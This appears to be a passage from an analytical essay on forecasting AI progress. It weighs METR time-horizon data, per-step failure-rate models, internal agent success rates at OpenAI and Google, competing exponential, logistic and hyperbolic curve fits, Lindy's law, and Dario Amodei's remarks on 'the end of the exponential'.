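The first tests used two families of open-weight models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest models almost always got the first turn right. Yet even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure rate. Larger models took considerably longer to reach it than smaller ones, and the benefit of size didn't seem to diminish. But each family had at most four sizes, too few to establish a scaling law.

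Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's history of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors this history contained, the more often the model made a mistake on turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors, whereas Qwen3's reasoning models did not.

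In a final test, models had to add up as many numbers as they could in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out intermediate steps, even very large models managed no more than about six. GPT-5, a reasoning model, added 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 would need an accuracy of about 99.99% per step, and Claude Sonnet 4 about 99.95%. That difference of 0.04 percentage points would barely show up on an ordinary benchmark, but it lets GPT-5 add five times as many numbers.

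The experiment is better evidence for the arithmetic than for how models will perform on real jobs. The addition task is artificial, and a model can do parts of a sum in any order, whereas later steps in a real project often depend on earlier ones. The scoring also gives no credit for noticing and fixing a mistake. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks.

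### Whether the failure rate is constant

The formula for length assumes that a model is equally likely to fail at every step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this assumption explained METR's results on longer tasks quite well when each minute of human work is treated as a step. Each model would then have a half-life equal to its 50% horizon. A model with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

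Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, described an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one parameter, k, to the model. With h as the 50% horizon, Hamilton's curve comes to

success rate = 0.5^((t / h)^k).

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant. When k is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task continues. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. For people, the estimate was about 0.37. Two workers with the same 50% horizon but different values of k would perform differently on shorter and longer tasks:

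| Task length | k = 1 (constant rate) | k = 0.6 (AI models) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are also evidence against a constant failure rate. A constant rate would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, or 3 hours 50 minutes for this model. METR estimates the 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, so the success rate falls much more gradually with task length than the half-life model predicts.

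The declining failure rate in METR's results need not conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that accuracy gets worse over time. METR's results come from many tasks of different difficulty, and such a mixture can produce the decline by itself. Suppose a model fails 5% of steps on half its tasks and 0.1% on the other half. Its average failure rate per step is 2.55% at the start. After 50 steps, it has failed most of the harder tasks, and the average rate on the remaining tasks is below 0.5%, even though the model hasn't improved during any of them. Every run in Sinha and colleagues' experiment was the same kind of task, so this effect was absent.

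The case that small gains in accuracy lead to large gains in task length is no weaker without the assumption of a constant failure rate. Ord reports that k barely changed as models improved over the years, and that progress came from lower failure rates throughout the task. With k at 0.6, halving the failure rate at every point makes the horizon about 3.2 times as long, compared with twice as long under a constant rate.

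Very reliable performance is harder to predict because the estimate depends heavily on the curve used. For a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the 99% horizon is about nine minutes if the failure rate is constant, and about 30 seconds if the rate falls over time with k = 0.6. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's curve because he finds it more plausible apart from the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

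### Tasks inside AI companies

Benchmark tasks have to be clear enough for a computer to grade. Researchers at AI companies give agents much messier work, and data from OpenAI and Google suggest that agents can reliably complete only much shorter tasks there than on benchmarks. Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

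According to Naam, horizons derived from ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, which implies internal figures of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. By the same comparison, the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, is more than 100 times too high. Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October.

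OpenAI has published two reports with the underlying data. For one of them, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them. According to a LessWrong discussion of the report, OpenAI randomly sampled 2% of conversations from January to July. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also announced in the report that it had built an "automated research intern" able to carry out tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The two claims are compatible because the intern works under human direction and OpenAI's definition doesn't require it to succeed 80% of the time.

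In November, OpenAI published an update, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, with success rates for work that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures allow a rough check on whether the gap is growing. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, and draw a curve of METR's form through each month's pair of percentages, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 10 minutes in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% estimates are much less certain, because they require extending the curve far below the groups' two-hour minimum and small changes in the percentages would alter them considerably.

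*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI rose at 16.4 points a year, which would be 9.6 points over the same seven months. By the five-point rule, the 80% horizon should have doubled almost twice in that time, but the rough calculation gives less than half a doubling. This supports Naam's claim that reliable performance on real work has improved more slowly than benchmarks imply. On tasks that agents complete about half the time, however, progress was fairly close to the benchmark trend.

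### Task selection and expert speed

The internal success rates depend partly on which tasks researchers delegate. OpenAI warned that changes in what they delegate may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). These changes matter because agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

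Suppose those two rates stay fixed, and researchers delegate only these two kinds of work but raise the share of monitoring tasks from 10% to 40%. The overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%, although the agents haven't improved. The opposite can happen too. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more higher-level and longer tasks over time. If the tasks in each time group also became harder, the success rate would understate the agents' progress and could level off while they kept improving.

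Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show whether this happened there. More broadly, the contents of Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) list the findings that AI research and development has not accelerated significantly end to end, and that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

Differences in human speed can explain a large part of Naam's gap. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimates how long a task takes someone who knows the field but has no experience with that task. An OpenAI researcher knows the company's code and may finish the same work much faster. If the time estimates at OpenAI assume such a researcher, a one-hour task there could be a ten-hour task on METR's scale. Naam acknowledges that the difference could be up to tenfold but objects that the gaps are wider.

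Even so, a tenfold correction would reduce the gaps from 33 and 41 times to 3.3 and 4.1 times. That leaves about two doublings, or seven to eight months of progress at four months per doubling, compared with around 20 months for the full gaps. But tenfold is the upper end of the estimate, and a constant difference in speed would not explain why the gap has grown.

Longer tasks can still be worth delegating when the 80% horizon is short. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, checking the agent's result takes 20 minutes, and a failed attempt leaves nothing to salvage. Delegating saves about 21 minutes on average at a 23% success rate and about 63 minutes at 46%, so doubling the success rate roughly triples the time saved. OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly. When asked what they would give up to keep them for three months, their median answers were 30% of their team's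 compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These choices were hypothetical, but they would make little sense if agents were only worth using when they succeeded 80% of the time.

### Human-level performance

Human experts set the upper limit of many AI tests. If experts wrote the answer key, a model can't score higher by giving a better answer than theirs. The time horizon has a related problem, because METR can't time a person on a task that nobody can complete. If models kept improving beyond human ability, their scores on tests with expert-written answers would therefore appear to level off, and their time horizons would be beyond what METR could measure.

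In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think progress could soon plateau near human level or continue far beyond it. Growth in a finite system eventually meets limits and follows an S-curve, and they allow that current methods could reach their limits by the end of the decade. This implies that there is a ceiling somewhere, but gives no reason to expect it at human level. The ability of human experts reflects human biology and training, which have no obvious connection to the limits of computer systems.

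Recent results in mathematics and computing are evidence against a ceiling there, at least in those fields. Genewein and colleagues mention the AI-generated Navier–Stokes proof and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about the speed of quantum computers. The second is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. AI systems have also found faster methods of multiplying matrices. Experts don't need to know the answers to such problems beforehand, so we can use these results to measure progress even after AI systems score near the maximum on a test like FrontierMath. They are harder to turn into a trend, since nobody knows in advance how difficult an open problem is.

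The evidence is weaker for work that a computer can't check. OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than their agents at choosing promising ideas and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that one of them, who works on pre-training, was not at all sure this advantage would last.

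If capability leveled off near human performance, the amount of work AI systems do could still grow rapidly. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If this continued, a job that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $15,000 in eight years, and a company could run it tens of thousands of times for $1 billion.

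## Telling an exponential from an S-curve in the data

Growth in a finite system has to slow eventually, so the exponential trend in AI time horizons is presumably the early part of some S-curve. Several people have fitted curves to METR's horizons to find out how far along it we are, with very different results. One team concluded that the inflection point had passed in June 2025. Another analyst, using much the same measurements, found curves that reach infinity between November 2025 and November 2026.

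### Why early data leave the ceiling open

A simple formula relates an exponential to a logistic curve that starts out with it. If E is the value the exponential has reached and L is the logistic curve's ceiling, the logistic curve stands at

y = E / (1 + E / L).

While E is small compared with L, the two are almost equal. The gap between them, as a share of the exponential, is exactly y / L, which is also the share of the ceiling that the logistic curve has reached. At 1% of its ceiling it is 1% below the exponential, at 10% it is 10% below, and at the inflection point it is half as high. Its growth rate has fallen by the same percentage. The table shows an invented quantity with no ceiling, a ceiling of 1,000 and a ceiling of 100:

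| Doublings of the exponential | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.98 | 3.85 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 24.2 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 39.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 71.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91.1 |

Suppose each measurement can be off by 20% in either direction. Growth toward a ceiling of 100 times the starting value then looks exponential until about the fifth doubling, when the quantity has already reached a quarter of the ceiling. At that point, a ceiling of 1,000 times the starting value would put the quantity only 3% below the exponential. Averaging many measurements helps less than one might hope, because the analyst has to estimate the growth rate from the same data, and a slightly slower exponential can account for most of an early bend.

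METR's horizons are much noisier than those in this example. METR estimated the recent doubling time at 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161. If horizons had reached a tenth of their ceiling, the doubling time would have lengthened by a ninth, from 131 to 146 days, still well inside that interval.

The height of the ceiling is harder to estimate than the date of the inflection point. A ceiling ten times as high delays the inflection by only 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months if horizons double every four months. Misjudging the date by a year can therefore mean misjudging the ceiling by nearly a factor of ten. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects logistic fits for now because small differences in the early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

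Early case counts in an epidemic have the same limitation. Imagine a disease that starts with one case, doubles every three days at first and eventually infects everyone. After 15 days there are about 32 cases, whether the outbreak is in a town of 10,000 or a city of a million. The turning point, when half the people have caught it, comes after about 40 days in the town and 60 in the city. Forecasters could predict this difference from a census, but not from the first 32 cases. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander notes that forecasters can predict an epidemic if they know how fast the disease spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people are susceptible. The number of susceptible people sets the ceiling, and forecasters need a source other than the early case counts to estimate it.

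A reanalysis of METR's results, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, shows how much this matters for AI. It fits four trends to the models' ability, measured on a scale where a straight line means an exponentially growing time horizon. All four predict the models' passes and failures about equally well, but they give very different dates for reaching longer horizons at 50% success:

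| Trend in ability | One month of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off at a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

A METR researcher replied that the alternatives to the straight line would probably fit badly for older models, which METR's data cover back to GPT-2 in 2019. The post's author then added the older models and repeated the comparison, and the four trends still fit about equally well.

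### A logistic curve fitted to METR's horizons

The most prominent attempt to find the inflection point is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), from the University of Pennsylvania. The paper fits a logistic curve to the 50% horizons, by release date, of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The fit uses the ceiling, steepness and midpoint that minimise the mean squared error. Its inflection point is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. METR had also considered a logistic curve but had put its inflection point far in the future.

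Ge and colleagues report an average squared error of 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. These figures must be in squared minutes, because every horizon in the data was below three hours. The logistic curve therefore missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

The comparison favours the logistic curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimize this same error, whereas METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. On a log scale, a 25% miss counts the same for every model, but in squared minutes it counts far more for the newest ones. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so a 25% miss is 1 minute and adds 1 to the total. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, so a 25% miss is 34 minutes and adds about 1,170. The logistic curve could therefore miss GPT-4's horizon by a large percentage with little effect on its total error, whereas METR's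 exponential could not.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair. They also fitted a more flexible model that combines two exponentials and includes METR's single exponential as a special case, so it could have done at least as well. Its error was 2,875, more than eight times METR's, because they had fitted it to the individual passes and failures instead of the horizons. Since the fitting method can change the error this much, we can't use the errors to determine which shape is right.

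Even when both curves are fitted by the same method, comparing how closely they fit the data favors the logistic. A logistic curve with a high enough ceiling is practically an exponential, so the best logistic curve can never fit worse than the best exponential, and because it has one more number to adjust, it will nearly always fit a little better. The real test is which curve better predicts new models. Ge and colleagues say their main limitation is that they judged every curve on the data they had used to fit it, because 15 models were too few to set some aside.

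There is also a reason to prefer the log scale. Minimizing squared error makes sense when all the measurements have errors of similar size, and METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, so they are similar in size on a log scale but not in minutes. An uncertainty of a factor of two means a few minutes for GPT-4 and hours for GPT-5. Minimizing squared error in minutes gives the most weight to the measurements with the largest errors.

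Ge and colleagues in effect fitted their curve to the reasoning models released between September 2024 and November 2025. On linear axes, those models lie close to a straight line. A logistic curve is straightest around its inflection point, so a fit dominated by these models will tend to put the inflection somewhere in that period, which includes June 2025.

The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim than its main text. The abstract states that the data do not support exponential growth, even over short periods, while the main text calls continued exponential growth plausible and says a plateau deserves equal consideration. The title of the February version is a question, with the subtitle *A Competing Hypothesis*. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats that the inflection point has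 already passed and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The main text's weaker claim and the earlier title suit the evidence better, because the data were compatible with both an exponential and an S-curve.

### The ceiling and the next models

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling, but we can estimate it from an exponential fitted to METR's horizons up to GPT-5. A reader called gjm gives this fit in the comments on the 2025 post *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*. It passes through about 1 hour 40 minutes on 6 June 2025, and doubling that value would put the ceiling at roughly 3.3 hours.

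GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection point, when the curve must already have been above half its ceiling. If the curve passes close to GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, the ceiling can't be much above twice that, or about 4.6 hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 had exceeded both figures before the preprint appeared. METR added it to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, and now estimates its horizon at 4 hours 53 minutes. It isn't among the 15 models. On 20 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon of about 12 hours is more than three and a half times the estimated ceiling.

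These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Ge and colleagues used results from METR's original 170 tasks, and METR has since changed the suite. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14, and it changed the estimates for 14 older models somewhat (METR, 2026). The choice of tasks often changes METR's estimates by a factor of two. Doubling the ceiling to allow for this gives 6.6 hours, or 9.1 hours using the upper limit. Opus 4.6 is above both, and so is METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours.

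*I underestimated AI capabilities again* does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR has little data on long tasks, but it still shows that progress was faster than its author expected. The median forecast was for the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40. The 2019–2025 trend alone would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. By February, a model had already reached half the median forecast.

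So a ceiling of three or four hours was wrong, and the exponential predicted the next models better. These models don't rule out an S-curve with a much higher ceiling. Refitting the logistic curve with the new models will give a later inflection point and a higher ceiling, but neither estimate will be much more reliable than before.

A future bend in METR's chart might come from the suite running out of long tasks, but it might also come from using human time to measure difficulty, because that scale can be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and instead fits whatever rising curve best matches the results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a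 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

If models improved at a steady pace, their time horizons would grow quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then more slowly. On a log-y plot, the curve would steepen and then flatten, even though the pace of improvement hadn't changed. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the overall exponential trend, but their result is a reason to distrust explanations of individual bends in it.

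### Several S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues have a second argument, which does not depend on a single logistic curve. They suggest that the exponential trend is really a series of technologies, each with its own S-curve. In their model, the horizon h of a model released on date d is

h = g₁ · b(d) · (1 + g₂ · r(d)).

- **b(d)** is a logistic curve for base capability, which comes from pre-training and other training that doesn't involve reasoning.
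- **r(d)** is a logistic curve for reasoning ability. It is zero for models without reasoning.
- **g₁ and g₂** are constants that scale the two contributions.

This model's fit put the inflection point for base capability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026, four months after the preprint came out. On the single curve, the inflection had already passed when the preprint came out.

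The June 2026 date implies a limit on further growth. By then, b and r have each reached at least half their maximum, so each can at most double again, and the horizon can rise to at most four times the model's June 2026 value. If horizons continued to double every four months, they would pass this limit by February 2027, but METR can't reliably measure horizons that long with its current tasks. Anthropic's internal capability index showed no slowdown through October 2026. The index covers one company and uses a different measure, but it doesn't support a bend in June.

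To show how such a series can look exponential, Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about k logistic curves multiplied together. Each rises from 0 to 1, and their inflection points are evenly spaced, at times α, 2α and so on up to kα:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα).

Here σ is the standard logistic curve, x is time and α is at least 2. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Well before its inflection point, each curve grows exponentially at a rate of about 1. Well after it, the rate is close to 0. The product therefore goes through three phases:

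- **Before x = 0**, all k curves are growing, and f grows roughly as e^(kx).
- **Between 0 and kα**, the growth rate drops by about 1 each time another curve passes its inflection point, so f is approximately exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²).
- **After kα**, f lies between ¼ and 1, so it can rise at most fourfold.

With four curves, the growth rate falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. The product may grow rapidly for a long time, but its growth rate falls throughout. On a log-y plot it never bends upward, because all the technologies are there from the start and can only level off.

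METR's data bent upward after 2023, so the theorem doesn't describe what happened. The formula with b and r describes it better, because the reasoning factor equals 1 until reasoning models arrive and then adds growth. A new technology can speed up the trend as long as it wasn't already contributing to it.

Whether the trend continues then depends on how often new methods arrive. Suppose each one eventually makes the horizon 16 times as long, which is four doublings. If a new method arrives every 16 months, the horizon doubles every four months on average. If the wait lengthens to 32 months, the doubling time becomes eight months. If no more arrive, the horizon grows only until the existing methods stop producing gains.

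On this view, Ge and colleagues write, anyone who extends METR's line is predicting that breakthroughs will keep coming. They accept that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade but see no guarantee that this will continue. Their assumption that the effects of technologies multiply is also untested, as they acknowledge. If reasoning instead added a fixed number of hours to every model's horizon, the growth rates wouldn't add together in this way.

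Alexander gives the airspeed record as an example of a trend that ended. Three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, each improved until it reached its limit and something better replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for the next. A chart of earlier records could not have shown that the trend would end there. An engineer might have worked out the speed limit of the last engines, and an economist might have seen that there was no market for faster ones.

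*METR Time Horizons* makes this kind of forecast when it predicts that AI progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. The forecast relies on knowledge of how developers spend their compute, so we can check its reasoning before any slowdown appears in the time horizons.

### Curves that reach infinity

Mistakes like the one in the single logistic fit can also make growth look faster than exponential. In 2025, soon after METR measured GPT-5, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* proposed that the horizon follows

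H = A / (T − t)^q,

where A is a constant and the horizon becomes infinite at date T. The exponent q controls how abruptly this happens, and the date depends heavily on it:

| Exponent q | Date of infinite horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

The post considered exponents up to 3 the most plausible. At q = 1, the hyperbola's squared error was already a third of the exponential's, and it fell further as q rose. But the author fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared both on the horizons. Ge and colleagues' comparison has the same mismatch.

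When gjm fitted the exponential in the same way as the hyperbola, its error was 0.107, versus 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The author checked this, agreed, and added a correction at the top of the post. The first two dates have since passed without METR's horizons becoming infinite.

The same mismatch made both a curve that levels off and a curve that explodes look better than an exponential on largely the same AI models. Both curves could follow the newest models closely, while the exponential had been fitted to give old and new models equal weight. The reanalysis of four trends also tried a version with a singularity, but the estimated date of the singularity hardly moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about that date.

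*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds very fast growth by redefining the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than people. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. This trend suggests that models will reach human level in 2026 or 2027.

But this measure can become infinite even if a model is only slightly better than people. It is the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one. People's success rates fall more gradually as tasks get longer, so the model starts ahead and eventually drops behind. If a later model also starts ahead but its success rate falls as gradually as people's, the curves never cross and the horizon is infinite. Rapid growth in this measure may show that models are catching up with people on METR's tasks, but we can't extrapolate it like an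 ordinary trend in hours.

Epoch AI's test for acceleration was fairer because it scored each curve on AI models released after the ones used to fit it, so a curve couldn't score best merely by having more adjustable parameters. The test included a hyperbola, which didn't predict best, but no curve with a ceiling, so the result isn't evidence against an S-curve.

### How long a trend can be expected to last

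Alexander wrote his essay against people who answer every AI forecast by pointing out that all exponentials eventually become S-curves. He agrees that they do, but argues that forecasters tend to expect the bend far too soon. He gives three examples:

- **Birth rates.** In countries where they were falling steadily, the United Nations kept projecting that the decline was about to slow.
- **Solar power.** Year after year, the forecasts he cites expected new installations to level off, and they kept growing.
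- **AI.** Ge and colleagues get first place, because the next model after their analysis landed far above their curve.

These cases show that experts can call a plateau too early several times in a row. But Alexander chose them because the forecasts failed, so we can't use them to estimate how common this mistake is. A forecaster who correctly predicted when airspeed records would stop rising would not be on his list.

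He bases his own forecast on Lindy's law, a rule he offers for trends whose causes we don't understand. Under this rule, a process will last, on average, about as long again as it has lasted already. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, seven years before the essay, so the trend should continue for about another seven years. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

The calculation assumes that we are seeing the trend at a random moment in its life. If it ends within two years, it will have lasted less than nine years, so the seven years so far make up more than 7/9 of its life. The chance that a random moment falls in the last 2/9 is 2/9, or 22%, as Alexander says. In general, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *a* / (*a* + *s*) of lasting at least *s* more. When *a* is 7, this chance is one half at *s* = 7, so the median is seven more years. The mean is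 infinite because very long lives remain too likely, so "on average" is only correct if it refers to the median.

The result depends on when the trend started:

| Start of the trend | Years until May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 | 18% |
| 2019, start of the scaling era | 7 | 22% |
| 2024, first reasoning models | 2 | 50% |
| October 2025, faster progress at Anthropic | 0.6 | 77% |

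Alexander calls his choice of 2019 as the starting point somewhat arbitrary. But the rule he states elsewhere in the essay counts from the last time the trend changed shape. METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index both sped up in 2024, and counting from then would make the chance of another change within two years about 50%. He can defend 2019 by treating progress since then as a single trend of rapid improvement that has varied in speed. Then the 22% is the chance that rapid improvement ends, and a slowdown from doubling every four months to every eight wouldn't count.

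The rule also doesn't predict which way a trend will change. A trend can change by speeding up, as AI progress did in 2024 and 2025. If we count from the last change, the 50% includes the chance of further acceleration, so the chance of flattening is less than 50%.

It is also doubtful that we are observing the trend at a random moment. Someone who happens to walk past a geyser arrives at a random point in its cycle. But people ask how long AI progress will last because it has become fast and important, so they may be more likely to ask at some stages of the trend than at others. We don't know which stages, so assuming a random moment could make the estimate too high or too low.

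We also know things about AI that the rule leaves out. It gives a trend that has lasted seven years a 10% chance of lasting another 63. If horizons doubled every four months for that long, they would become about 10⁵⁷ times as long, which nobody expects. We also know that spending on compute can't keep growing at its present rate into the 2030s. The rule gives a 36% chance that the trend ends by May 2030, but anyone who expects compute growth to slow around 2028 or 2029 should put the chance higher, unless they think AI's help with research will make up for it.

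Alexander would accept this kind of reasoning. He wants people who predict a plateau to either explain what will cause it, with figures for things like data centres and algorithmic progress, or use Lindy's law as their default. Ge and colleagues did offer a cause, arguing that base capabilities had already levelled off and that reasoning would follow. But they tried to get the date from the horizons alone, and those data couldn't provide it. People who predict that the exponential will continue also need a reason to expect enough compute or enough new methods.

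## What forecasters mean by the end of the exponential

Some people who say that the exponential is ending expect AI progress to stall, while others expect AI to match the best human experts within a few years. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that the public had failed to notice "how close we are to the end of the exponential". He meant nearly the opposite of a plateau, though anyone who remembered the talk of a scaling wall in 2024 could have heard his remark as a forecast of one.

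He was describing how models had gone from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a college student, then to early PhD and professional work, and further still in programming. The "end" is the point where this progress produces what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use the same software as people who work at a computer. He found it absurd that the public was still arguing about familiar political issues when this was so near.

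### Five claims

Forecasters use "the end of the exponential", and similar phrases such as "hitting a wall", to make at least five different claims. The table shows how each claim would change the forecast of a hypothetical forecaster who is waiting for a model that scores 45 points above today's best on the ECI. As in the earlier example, compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency grows threefold a year, and the index rises 14.9 points a year.

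| Claim | Example | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| None | The trend continues | 3.0 |
| Inputs stop growing as fast | Compute grows twofold a year | 4.2 |
| Each input buys less than the known law predicts | Each multiplication of effective compute adds a third fewer points | 4.5 |
| Yearly progress slows | Both of these changes happen | 6.3 |
| A measure reaches its ceiling | The best-known benchmark saturates next year | 3.0 |
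| The trend reaches the level that matters | The milestone is 15 points away, not 45 | 1.0 |

Slower growth in inputs or weaker returns delay the milestone only if yearly progress slows as a result. Better methods can make up for a slower build-out of data centres, and a developer with enough money can make up for weaker returns by buying more compute. A saturated benchmark doesn't change the date of the milestone, but forecasters who mistake the benchmark's ceiling for a plateau in capability will predict a later one. If the capability level that matters is close, timelines get shorter, whether or not progress continues beyond it.

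### What Amodei expects

Amodei puts the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. He attributes about half of the remaining 10% to disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories, and the other half to tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Later in the interview he raises the ten-year figure to 95% or even 99%. He also has a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it will take one to two years, or perhaps one to three. He expects AI to be able to do programming from start to finish in one or two years.

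Amodei's figures of a 50% chance within three years and a 90% chance within ten match a constant chance of about 21% a year. If the country of geniuses hadn't arrived by February 2029, these figures would still imply an 80% chance that it would arrive by February 2036. So Amodei shouldn't change his mind much if it hasn't arrived by 2029, but he should if it still hasn't by 2036.

He expects progress to speed up on the way. In February he estimated that AI coding tools made Anthropic's overall progress 15% to 20% faster, up from about 5% six months earlier, and he expected the effect to keep growing. METR's estimates for the autumn, which are very uncertain, imply that AI had sped up progress by roughly 60%.

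Amodei describes separate exponentials for capability and for adoption, which lags behind it. He also describes a third, for Anthropic's revenue, which grew about tenfold a year to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He expects revenue growth to slow, perhaps within the year, because the size of the economy limits it.

He thinks growth in compute will eventually slow for the same reason. By his rough figures, the industry's compute triples each year and would reach about 300 gigawatts in 2029, with each gigawatt costing $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Three more triplings would bring the annual cost to at least $81 trillion in 2032, well above the roughly $50 trillion that Patel gives for all human wages. Amodei expects AI to raise economic growth to 10% or 20% a year, which is far too slow to pay for compute that triples annually.

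He sees no departure from the known law on returns. He says pre-training still brings gains and RL shows the same log-linear pattern on a wide variety of tasks. So he predicts that capability will reach the level that matters, revenue growth will slow, and compute growth will slow later.

Patel doubts that Amodei's spending matches his forecast. A company that expects a country of geniuses within three years should want as much compute as it can get, and Anthropic was buying less than some rivals. Amodei answers that companies have to reserve data centres one to two years ahead, and that he is less sure about adoption than about capability. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute for 2027 and earned only $800 billion in revenue, it would go bankrupt. So a company might hold back even if it expected the technology soon, and outsiders can't infer much about Amodei's timelines from what Anthropic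 buys.

### The wall of 2024

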